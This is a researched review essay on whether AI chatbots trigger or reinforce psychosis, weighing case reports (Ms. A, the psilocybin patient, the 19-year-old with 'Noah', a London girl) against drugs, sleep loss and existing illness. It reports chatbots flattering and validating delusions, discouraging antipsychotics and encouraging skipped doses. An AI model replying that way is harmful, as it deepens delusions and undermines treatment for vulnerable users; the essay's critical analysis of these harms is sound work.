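Olisaeloka and colleagues describe the pathway as "probabilistic rather than deterministic", meaning that its ingredients raise the chance of psychosis when they occur together. They say it does not imply that chatbots are harmful in themselves. As a made-up example, suppose that in one year psychosis develops in 10 of every 1,000 vulnerable people who use chatbots lightly, 30 of every 1,000 who use them heavily, and 1 of every 1,000 other people, however much they use them. If the light and heavy users are otherwise alike, heavy use accounts for 20 extra cases per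 1,000 vulnerable heavy users. Those 20 people were "already at risk", but they would have stayed well that year if they had used chatbots lightly.

In reality, the light and heavy users might not be alike. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that heavy use then makes their illness worse. In that case, some of the 20 would have become ill anyway. The model can't be used to work out how many, because it describes a mechanism without estimates of how much each factor contributes.

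The word "vulnerable" can also cover too much. Olisaeloka and colleagues include people with mental health problems and people who know little about how AI works, while Kumari and Otermans add loneliness, low self-esteem and stress. Nearly every patient will have at least one such vulnerability. If a doctor can always find one after the fact, no case could count against the claim that chatbots harm only people at risk. Kumari and Otermans themselves mention anecdotal reports of people with no known history of mental disorder.

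Researchers could test this claim by measuring people's vulnerability first. Hudon and Stip suggest recording how many hours people use chatbots, how often they use them at night and how emotional the conversations are. Researchers could then see whether heavier use does more harm to people with past trauma, poor sleep or schizotypal traits, which are lasting oddities of thought and perception that resemble mild psychotic symptoms. If heavy use did as much harm to everyone else, this view would be wrong about who is in danger.

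### Mania after heavy drug use

Two case reports from 2026 show what reinforcement can look like in patients whose illness had another likely cause, or had already begun.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. At a recreational event, he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been "rewired and perfected" and that scientists should study it. About a week after the event, his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department in England.

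He later gave his doctors a transcript of the conversation, so they did not have to rely on his memory. One reply was "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Others offered promotional and branding ideas for spreading his revelations. But ChatGPT also advised him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

ChatGPT's replies were most telling when he had doubts. He asked whether his experiences were real, and later what mania was and why he was in the hospital. Clinicians had recorded his grandiose delusions as fixed, but these questions suggest he was still unsure. ChatGPT replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was asking for care, which was a strength. This reply presented his doubt as evidence that nothing was wrong. A friend could have used the same question to try to persuade him to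 accept treatment.

Doctors prescribed him the antipsychotic olanzapine. ChatGPT's replies discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act because his disinhibited behavior put him and others at risk. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Within two weeks he was sleeping normally and his grandiose ideas had faded. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

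Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. That seems right for the start of the illness. The transcript begins after the drug use, and the drugs and lost sleep could have produced mania without any conversation. The chatbot more plausibly supported beliefs he already had and gave him an argument against treatment.

Even ChatGPT's effect on his treatment is uncertain. Weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, he refused olanzapine again at a private hospital, so he might have refused it in the emergency department even without ChatGPT. He also kept recovering without the drug, so his first refusal may have done him little harm. His improvement on the ward doesn't show that restricting chatbots worked either, because he had also stopped taking recreational drugs, started olanzapine and caught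 up on sleep.

### A chatbot called Noah

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old patient with a history of social anxiety who was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on paliperidone, an antipsychotic, he had improved only a little.

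His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. A peer support worker who got on well with him found out why. He was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". When he told Noah his concerns about paliperidone, its replies supported his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

His doctors replaced the daily pills with a long-acting injection, which he and his parents agreed to. They told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't argue with him about whether Noah was right. In weekly sessions, they explained how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users. He deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and joined an in-person group for social anxiety. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he said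 he was disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

The young man's delusions had brought him into treatment before his evenings with Noah took over, so the chatbot did not cause his illness. But it probably encouraged him to miss his medicine. That could have had serious consequences, because a doctor who doesn't know that a patient is skipping pills may conclude that the drug has failed and try a higher dose or a different drug.

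This case also has rival explanations. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot a likely contributor, but say that his lack of insight into his illness may also have led him to skip doses. Many people with psychosis stop taking their medicine without encouragement. His stability closely tracked his injections, which suggests that the missed doses mattered, but not that Noah was why he missed them. The published account also lacks a chat log of the kind Shah and Morrin had.

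Girgis thinks cases like this, in which a chatbot convinces someone with an existing disorder to stop their medication, are probably more common than the kind the media report. If so, much of the harm from chatbots may be to people who already had a disorder, so nobody would blame their psychosis on a chatbot.

### Whether reinforcement is a kind of causing

When a clinician says that a chatbot "merely" or "only" reinforced a delusion, the chatbot's effect sounds small. Its actual size depends on how much the person's conviction rose and what would have happened without the chatbot.

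Girgis says that a chatbot might raise someone's conviction in an idea from 1 to 2 percent, from 65 to 67, or from 99 to 100. The first two changes might never matter. He calls the last the worst-case scenario, because the idea has then become a delusion. A chatbot that caused that change would have set off a psychotic episode by reinforcing an idea.

However, someone at 99 percent might well have reached 100 within days without a chatbot. The case for blaming the chatbot is stronger for someone who had been at 60 percent for years, like Beth, and reached 100 after a month of nightly conversations. "Reinforced" is accurate because the idea was there before, but it is an odd word for such a large change, and it leaves out that she used to be able to doubt the idea.

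A chatbot can disrupt treatment without making a patient more convinced of his delusions. If the 19-year-old would otherwise have taken his pills and recovered sooner, then Noah harmed him by helping to prolong his illness. Girgis says that very good outcomes in psychosis almost always depend on patients staying on their medication for life, so replies that turn a patient against it could do as much harm as replies that bring on an episode.

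People who hold this view can reasonably reply that they never called reinforcement harmless. The Columbia researchers say that chatbots need urgent study even if they affect only people on the edge of illness, because more than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. If chatbots made 1 percent of those illnesses begin sooner, they would affect more than 10,000 people a year. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The Columbia group's qualifier "alone" and Hudon's "outright" also make their claims consistent with what happened to Beth.

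The view also does not excuse the companies, since someone can think that only vulnerable people are in danger and still think that the manufacturer should fix the product. Amandeep Jutla, who oversees the Columbia group's experiments on chatbot replies, responded to the case report by Pierre and colleagues in a letter to a psychiatric journal, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* (2026). He traced the danger to the product. Chatbots communicate in text as people do, companies optimize them for engagement, and their output tends to follow the content and style of whatever the user types.

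Their better reply to the argument against "merely" is that, although a chatbot did harm if it turned a doubtful idea into a delusion, nobody has shown that this happened to a particular patient. The man in the emergency department had taken a large amount of psilocybin, and the 19-year-old was already psychotic. This is a good reason to be cautious about blaming chatbots, and equally about saying they "only" reinforce delusions, since nobody has shown that these patients would have done just as badly without a chatbot.

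Girgis's advice on treatment suggests he thinks chatbots have a real effect on delusions. He says the most important step is to reduce or stop the person's chatbot use before their delusions become fixed. This would do little for someone like Adam, who was going to become ill anyway, but could help someone like Beth a lot. If patients became less convinced of their delusions when they stopped using a chatbot and nothing else changed, that would be fairly good evidence that the chatbot had been keeping them convinced. But in both published cases, the doctors restricted the chatbot and changed the patient's medication at around the same time.

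## The view that a chatbot can set off a first psychosis

The cases of the man who took psilocybin and the 19-year-old who confided in Noah are weak evidence on whether a chatbot can start a psychosis, because drugs or an existing illness explain how theirs began. Some psychiatrists think that in other patients the chatbot is a precipitating factor for a first episode, a view that doesn't require believing it could do this to just anyone. Pierre and colleagues at UCSF suggest that chatbots might provoke full delusions in people who already lean toward delusion-like beliefs. They also raise the much bolder possibility that chatbots induce delusions in people with no clear proneness to psychosis.

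Their main evidence is a single patient, whom they call Ms. A. She is the young woman whose case several outlets retold in January.

### Ms. A's two hospital stays

Ms. A was 26, worked in medicine and had never had psychosis or mania. She had diagnoses of depression, generalized anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder, neither of which is a psychotic illness.

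She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but she had never used a chatbot. She first opened ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. Along with mundane questions, she asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

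She spent another sleepless night on these questions. She typed in more details about her brother and told the chatbot to use "magical realism energy" to "unlock" information about him. ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of his "digital footprints" and said that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she could use them to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, one reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

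Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized. She talked fast, jumped from idea to idea, and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors tapered the venlafaxine, withheld the methylphenidate and tried three antipsychotics in turn. On the third, cariprazine, her delusions disappeared. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder.

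Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, told it to act as a therapist and talked with it at length about a man she was getting to know. By then the chatbot ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, she lost sleep because of a flight, and the belief about her brother came back.

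| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36 hours short, then another night awake | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Venlafaxine and methylphenidate | Taking both | Taking both again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after the first stay |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, with replies that encouraged the belief | GPT-5, with long conversations but little encouragement |
| Delusions | Contact with her brother; ChatGPT was testing her | Contact with her brother; ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone |
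| Hospital stay | Seven days | Three days |

Pierre and colleagues think the two stays fit either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fueled by lack of sleep. The diagnosis matters for the question of cause. If Ms. A has bipolar disorder, she would quite possibly have had a manic episode at some point without any chatbot, and ChatGPT could at most have brought it forward, as happened to Beth. If she had a brief psychotic disorder, it is easier to imagine her staying well without ChatGPT. Her rapid speech and racing ideas are typical of mania, but two short episodes are too little evidence for a firm diagnosis.

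### Whether ChatGPT helped to form her delusion

Pierre and colleagues argue both for and against the chatbot having caused the psychosis. Against it, they note that Ms. A had a mood disorder, took a prescribed stimulant, slept too little and described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". Delusions about technology are common among patients today, so a person who became psychotic in 2025 might well have had one about a chatbot regardless of what set off the illness. They also note that her second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the idea that the chatbot's role was "more coincidental than causal".

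Pierre and colleagues conclude, mainly from the chat logs, that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming Ms. A's delusions. Its replies were addressed to her and were about her brother, unlike the television broadcasts that some patients mistake for personal messages. Pierre told MedPage Today, in an article on the case, that the problem is not limited to people who are already psychotic.

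In the logs, Ms. A introduced both the idea of an AI brother and the talk of magic. Amandeep Jutla told Live Science that a chatbot has "no epistemic independence", so its users are "essentially chatting" with themselves. That describes the origin of the idea well, but the chatbot supplied the list of footprints and the resurrection tools. The claim about the tools was roughly true, because companies do sell "griefbots" that imitate the dead. She read it in the middle of the night, as support for the belief that her brother was waiting to be found.

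There is good evidence that ChatGPT's replies encouraged the delusion while it was forming, but we can't tell from the logs whether it would have formed anyway. The woman had barely slept for two nights, was taking a stimulant and was grieving for her brother, so she might have developed the same delusion while reading his old emails.

Her second episode doesn't show that ChatGPT played no part in the first. It does show that she could become psychotic without much encouragement from ChatGPT once she was short of sleep, back on her old drugs and off the antipsychotic. But by then she had already held the belief with full conviction, and an old delusion may return more easily than a new one forms.

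Ms. A had probably worked long shifts before, and probably while taking the same drugs, without becoming psychotic, but she had never used a chatbot before the night of her first episode. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT set off the psychosis, because every first episode follows a night that was unusual in some way, and she may never have been so tired before.

In the sleep-deprivation experiments described earlier, delusions began only after about 72 hours awake. Ms. A seems to have become delusional somewhat sooner, but those volunteers were healthy and weren't taking stimulants. Work kept her awake for the first 36 hours, but she spent the next night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake, the chatbot caused some of her sleep loss, so the lost sleep isn't entirely a competing explanation.

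OpenAI responded to the case in the Wall Street Journal article that started the winter's coverage, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025). The company pointed to Ms. A's own account of her "magical thinking", the two prescription drugs she was taking and her lack of sleep before both hospital stays. All of this is true, and Pierre and colleagues had already published it. It is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT alone made her ill, but nobody involved in the case had said that it did. Under the stress-vulnerability model, one more stressor would be expected to set off an episode in a patient who already had several risk factors.

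OpenAI also said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, which fits Ms. A's remark that it was harder to manipulate. Her second hospital stay was shorter than her first, but her return to a drug that her doctors already knew would work seems a more likely reason for the quick recovery than the new model.

### Immersion and deification

Pierre and colleagues propose two "red flags" for AI-associated psychosis. One is immersion, which means talking to a chatbot for hours instead of sleeping or seeing people. The other is deification, which means regarding the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or even as something like a god. A red flag can be a useful warning sign for doctors whether or not it causes the illness. Immersion, for example, might be an early symptom, since people often withdraw from company during the prodrome, the period before a first psychosis.

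The evidence for immersion is Ms. A's case and similar stories in the press. For deification, Pierre and colleagues rely mostly on experiments with ordinary users. People tend to overestimate how accurate chatbots' answers are. They trust a chatbot more if they think it is intelligent, but thinking it is humanlike seems to matter less. People who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical and to want to use it. None of these experiments measured psychosis, so the idea that awe of a chatbot can lead to delusions is a guess.

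Ms. A fits only one of the red flags well, which is immersion. She knew how language models worked, talked about manipulating the chatbot and named it after a servant. She did come to believe that it was testing her, but that may have been a result of her psychosis. Pierre and colleagues suggest better AI literacy, sleep and "digital detoxes" as forms of prevention. Her case casts some doubt on the value of AI literacy, because she knew more about language models than most users and still became delusional.

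Pierre has elsewhere compared chatbots to a Ouija board, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison fits Ms. A better than deification does. People using a Ouija board push the pointer themselves without noticing and think the message comes from somewhere else, and the message can shake them even if they know exactly how the board works.

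The man in the English emergency department is a better example of deification. He told Shah and Morrin that he had used AI reliably at home and at work for years and had come to trust it as a source. During the episode he ignored advice from his family, friends and doctors. When he asked ChatGPT whether its answers were correct, ChatGPT said in one reply that they were "correct for your situation" and cited modern neuroscience. After he recovered, he put the same prompt into a different language model, which advised him to see a doctor.

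Karthik Sarma, one of Pierre's coauthors, has since begun turning similar ideas into a screening questionnaire, which he described in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* in the fall of 2026. Some of the questions come from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed. Others are new and cover preferring the chatbot to friends and family, believing it over human experts, and no longer being able to complete tasks without it. Sarma says none of these is necessarily a problem alone, but a combination may be. If researchers gave a questionnaire like this to people before they became ill, they could eventually learn whether the red flags predict anything.

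### The comparison with drugs and lost sleep

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and very few of them become psychotic, but that doesn't rule out chatbots as a trigger. Most people who use cannabis never develop a psychotic disorder, and nearly everyone has missed a night's sleep without becoming psychotic. Psychiatrists still accept both cannabis and sleep loss as triggers, because some people are vulnerable to them.

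Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan Medical School, compared chatbots to other possible triggers of psychosis, such as a breakup or taking a strong drug for the first time. He also lists the sudden loss of a relative, a pet or a job. Doctors who spoke to Schechner and Jargon expected research to show that long chatbot conversations are a risk factor for some people in the same way.

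The comparison removes an objection but adds no evidence that chatbots are a trigger. There are no experiments on chatbots comparable to those on sleep deprivation, and the case still rests on patients like Ms. A, who had also lost sleep.

A skeptic could also object that drugs and sleeplessness act directly on the brain, whereas a chatbot only supplies text. Taylor's list partly answers this, since it includes a breakup, which isn't a chemical either. A chatbot may also act through an accepted trigger, sleeplessness, by keeping people up at night. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest another route, though they propose it rather than report it as a finding. Heavy chatbot use may resemble a behavioral addiction, which could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis without any intoxication.

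In all these comparisons, the trigger acts on someone vulnerable. One of Sarma's three possibilities was that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no predisposition. By the fall of 2026 he thought this "unlikely", but added that "we don't know for sure". (Sarma has disclosed a relationship with OpenAI.) John Torous told JMIR that there was not yet definitive evidence that talking to a language model could lead to any kind of new-onset psychosis. Pierre would probably not disagree with either of them. He told MedPage Today that one of the biggest mysteries was how many people become ill without any earlier mental illness or other risk factor. Ms. A had at least one of these.

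### A girl with a fever

In Ms. A's case, the other possible explanations were drugs, lack of sleep and perhaps bipolar disorder. Physical illness can be another, as in the case of a 13-year-old girl in London that Aquilina (2026) describes in *Digital Echo Chambers*.

Her parents brought her to an emergency department after a week in which she had a runny nose, did not sleep, was confused on and off and behaved strangely. She had a slight fever and a fast heartbeat. She talked rapidly, believed that she was exceptionally important and that others could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

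Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Some replies contained false assurances that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," she said later, and she called it a replacement friend.

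Fever with confusion that comes and goes can be a sign of delirium or of an infection or inflammation of the brain. These conditions can cause delusions and hallucinations, and some are dangerous if a doctor considers only the patient's chatbot use and misses them. The hospital admitted her to a children's ward, and extensive tests found no underlying physical disease.

That result makes a serious brain illness much less likely, but physical factors may still have contributed. Aquilina thinks the girl probably did have a virus, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. A cold and caffeine would not normally make a child psychotic, but they could have made it harder for her to sleep. The timing fits these factors better than the chatbot, since she had been messaging it for three months and had been acutely ill for a week. But the ancestors in her hallucinations had already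 appeared in her chats, so the conversations probably affected what her psychosis was about.

Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive home treatment, which included the antipsychotic olanzapine. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Mood disorders ran in her family, and she had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts. The strongest alternative explanation is therefore bipolar disorder, which she might have developed without the chatbot. Aquilina lists school pressure and romantic rejection as precipitating factors, and says that chatbots may help to trigger or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risks.

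Coincidences like this are especially likely among young people. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, notes that people use generative AI the most at the ages when a prodrome usually occurs. According to RAND figures cited in the University of Michigan article, 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice.

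### Other first episodes

Few other published cases are as detailed. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* contains fewer cases than its abstract suggests. The abstract mentions 35 "reported instances" in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use, but most of these are not patients. The 35 include reviews, opinion articles, studies of therapy apps and a 2005 experiment on long-term relationships between people and computers.

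One of the real patients is a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion, and the resulting poisoning caused paranoia and hallucinations. If he would not otherwise have taken the bromide, the chatbot's advice was a cause of his psychosis, and a better established one than in Ms. A's case. But the harm came from a toxic chemical, and the same advice in a magazine would have done the same harm, so his case is not evidence about whether long, agreeable conversations can make people delusional.

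The man in Shah and Morrin's report was also having a first episode, but drugs were the likelier cause. He had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. Shah and Morrin say that only long-term follow-up could show whether he has bipolar disorder.

Clinicians in the New York Times survey described patients without earlier mental illness, and some former users have made similar claims in court. Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a prophet and that this led to psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, according to OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026). As with the girl in London, the diagnosis raises the question of whether he would have become ill anyway.

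In an amended complaint against OpenAI from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Allan Brooks's lawyers say that he had no earlier mental illness and used ChatGPT for about two years without trouble, until the product changed and it drew him into delusions in May 2025. If this is accurate, his genes and childhood can't explain the timing, because they were the same in April as in May. But his sleep, his worries and the length of his conversations could all have changed. The complaint's claims are also allegations by people who need to show that the product harmed them, and a plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to look for early symptoms of psychosis that went unnoticed.

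In October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism on a new paper, under a headline that described chatbots as appearing "to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The paper, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), synthesizes earlier research and includes no new patients. Its wording is weaker than the headline's. It describes emotional reliance on chatbots as "associated with" severe outcomes and says that feedback between user and chatbot "may amplify" delusional ideas, even in people who mostly use chatbots for practical tasks. The outcomes it lists include dependence, self-harm and the worsening of existing symptoms, but not a first psychosis.

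## The view that the label confuses several different things

Dependence, self-harm and worsening delusions are different problems, but news stories often put all of them under "AI psychosis". Some researchers think this is a major reason the argument about cause is so hard to settle. The label can cover a teenager in love with a chatbot, a man with schizophrenia who thinks ChatGPT is a god, and a woman whose first episode began during an all-night chat. The chatbot could have caused the problem in some of these cases and not in others.

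### A name with several definitions

Psychiatrists mostly diagnose from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Neither has an entry for AI psychosis, and many researchers who use the term are careful not to present it as a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip use it "strictly" as a descriptive label, and Olisaeloka and colleagues say that it doesn't map directly onto any existing diagnosis.

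Researchers define AI psychosis differently. For Olisaeloka and colleagues, it means delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify alongside sustained use of AI. Yeung and colleagues proposed a much broader definition in 2025, covering any psychiatric symptoms that begin or get worse after intense or prolonged use. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that this definition would include someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after using a chatbot. Such a person often knows that the worry is excessive and has not lost contact with reality.

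"AI-induced psychosis" names a cause that nobody has established. Tong and colleagues prefer the term for its "greater etiological precision" (precision about causes), yet they also say that they don't mean "induced" causally, so it is hard to see what the word adds. In October 2026, Psychiatric News used "AI psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis" interchangeably for the patients in a study that could not establish causation.

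Some of this confusion is older than chatbots. Nielsen and Osler point out that diagnostic manuals usually list the features of psychosis instead of defining it.

### The diagnoses that patients receive

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched Vanderbilt medical records and found 28 patients whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Eight had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia and three had brief psychotic disorder. One patient each had severe depression with psychotic features, substance-induced psychosis, and schizophreniform disorder, which resembles schizophrenia but has not lasted as long.

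These illnesses need different treatment. A patient with bipolar disorder may need a mood stabilizer for years, whereas someone whose psychosis came from a drug may mainly need to stop taking it. If a doctor wrote only "AI psychosis" in the notes, the next doctor would not know which illness to treat.

The list can't show that the existing diagnoses are good enough, because Bergson and colleagues included only patients already diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Eight of them had unspecified psychosis, the diagnosis that Ms. A's doctors gave her. Chatbot use probably wasn't what made these eight hard to classify, though a supporter of a new diagnosis might cite them as patients whom the manuals fail to describe. Half of the 28 patients in the study's comparison group, whose delusions featured AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use, also had unspecified psychosis.

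Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of the cases in the press may fit another existing diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, often without an obvious trigger, and clear up within days or weeks. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody knows what diagnosis most of the people in news stories would receive.

### What it takes to name a cause

Most psychiatric diagnoses describe symptoms and say nothing about what brought them on. Substance-induced psychotic disorder is an exception. *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5* sets out the criteria for cannabis:

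- The patient has delusions, hallucinations or both, and they cause significant distress or impairment.
- The symptoms began during or soon after intoxication.
- Cannabis is capable of producing such symptoms.
- An independent psychotic disorder, such as schizophrenia that was there already, does not explain them better.
- They do not occur only during delirium.

If the symptoms last longer than about a month, the doctor should consider a different diagnosis. For other substances, the symptoms may also begin during withdrawal or after a patient takes a medicine. According to *Opioid-Induced Psychosis in a Patient With Sickle Cell Disease*, the evidence can come from the patient's history, a physical examination or laboratory tests.

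Doctors can apply such criteria strictly. In *Medical evaluation of first presentation of psychotic symptoms in children and adolescents*, a psychiatrist, a pediatrician and a neurologist reviewed each case together and followed the records for up to a year. They attributed the symptoms to a drug or medicine only if the timing was clear, the patient had a documented improvement after stopping it, and no other explanation was more plausible.

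Suppose a doctor used the same standard to diagnose Ms. A, the patient in the UCSF case report, with "chatbot-induced psychotic disorder." The timing would fit. Her chat logs show when she used ChatGPT and what it replied, which is more than a urine test shows about cannabis. But the standard also requires that the agent be capable of producing psychosis. Studies that follow large numbers of people over time link cannabis use to psychotic illness. Whether chatbots can produce psychosis is in dispute, so the doctor would have to assume the answer to make the diagnosis.

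The rule about better explanations would also be hard to satisfy, because Ms. A had lost sleep, was taking a stimulant and might have bipolar disorder. Her recovery would add little evidence that the chatbot caused her psychosis, because her doctors changed her medication while she was away from it.

The one-month rule is hard to apply to chatbots because, unlike a drug, a belief picked up in conversation doesn't leave a person in a fairly predictable time. If a patient still had delusions two months after their last chat, they might have an independent illness, or the delusions might have outlasted the chats that started them.

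Even with these criteria, about a third of patients diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis are later diagnosed with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, according to *Clinical Variables and Peripheral Biomarkers Associated with Substance-Induced Psychotic Disorder*. A family history of schizophrenia-type disorders is among the main risk factors for psychotic symptoms in people who use recreational drugs. The later diagnosis doesn't prove that the drug played no part, since it may have set off the first episode of an illness the person was prone to. But a doctor who attributed psychosis to a chatbot after one episode would probably be wrong at least as often.

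Nielsen and Osler argue that such cases are too complex for the word "induced". They say that, at its worst, "AI-induced psychosis" is like "job loss psychosis", a caricature of how mental illness begins. But this argument would count equally against naming drugs as causes. The better objection to "AI-induced psychosis" is that there is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis than that drugs do.

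Psychiatry has also had a diagnosis, folie à deux, for a delusion acquired from another person. The previous editions of the diagnostic manuals called it "shared psychotic disorder" and "induced delusional disorder", but the current ones no longer list it separately. Dohnány and colleagues called the feedback between user and chatbot "technological folie à deux", which Nielsen and Osler think works only as a figure of speech. A chatbot is not psychotic, whereas in the classic condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not.

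### The wave that did not reach Boston

John Torous specializes in treating psychosis, so when he began reading about "AI psychosis" he expected many new patients at his clinic in Boston. He told the Harvard Gazette that they never came, and that the press described something very different from what he and his colleagues saw. People were not coming in to emergency departments and outpatient clinics and saying that AI had caused their illness, he said.

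This is reasonable evidence against a large epidemic, at least in Boston, but not against a rare effect. Patients with delusions are also unlikely to blame the chatbot, since they often don't think anything is wrong with them. The 19-year-old's doctors learned about "Noah" only through a peer support worker. Clinicians at Vanderbilt also had a different impression from Torous's.

Torous also warns that media reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of delusions or schizophrenia. Often the person has been staying up all night and seeing nobody, which he says "can certainly push people into psychosis" if they have a genetic predisposition. Reporters may have no way to learn about a relative's schizophrenia, which the family may not know about or want to mention. But even with a family history, the chatbot could still have contributed, since it may have kept the person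 awake.

He mainly objects that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis", which he thinks draws attention away from the people for whom AI-induced psychosis may be real. His example is a person who is developing schizophrenia, becomes suspicious of everything, and starts to say that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the person would probably still develop schizophrenia, so the case resembles Adam's.

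Torous contrasts this with a patient who has a diagnosed mental illness and is managing it well. The patient then begins a fake romance with a chatbot, talks to it all night, sleeps less and stops seeing people. Taking the chatbot away might do this patient a lot of good. A newspaper could describe both patients as cases of AI psychosis.

He would like doctors to stop asking whether something is AI psychosis and instead ask, "Is the AI the catalyst here, or is it not?" This is a better question because it is about what the chatbot did, but it is still the counterfactual question and is no easier to answer for an actual patient.

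Bergson and colleagues used medical notes to classify the chatbot's role for 28 patients, choosing from the four roles that Torous and colleagues had proposed. They classified it as an amplifier for 18 patients, the object of the delusion for six, a catalyst for three and a co-author for none. For the remaining patient, none of the roles fitted. The raters agreed about 83 percent of the time, which is fairly good for judgments from notes, but nobody has validated the categories clinically.

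The result depends heavily on what "amplifier" means. Torous told the Gazette that amplifier cases involve patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven of the 18 "amplifier" patients must have been in theirs. Bergson and colleagues had defined the role more loosely, as worsening existing symptoms, which could include the early symptoms of a first episode. The typology narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because on Torous's description those seven or more patients would not be amplifier cases, and some might count as catalyst cases.

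### Air looms, radio and television

People have had delusions about machines for at least two centuries. An account from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler call the account one of the oldest records of schizophrenia. In 1885 the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who thought tormentors were using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. Later patients thought the radio or television was sending them messages, and in 2004 psychiatrists reported a patient's experience of being a webcam.

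In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) conclude from this history that "AI psychosis" is most likely not a new diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler agree, and borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from a 2003 paper on the delusions of people with schizophrenia.

The argument relies on a distinction the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers drew between the form of an experience and its content. A person can see, remember or hallucinate a white mouse. The content is the same each time, but only the hallucination suggests an illness. Content is also a poor guide to which illness someone has. A patient who is convinced that the neighbors are spying might have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease. A belief that ChatGPT is divine doesn't identify the illness either, and basing a diagnosis on it would make about as little sense as diagnosing "television psychosis"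 in someone with delusions about television.

The Vanderbilt records fit this argument. They showed equal numbers of patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse and patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no record of chatbot use. Some of the second group may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but AI is in the news every day, and a person can have a delusion about it without ever using a chatbot.

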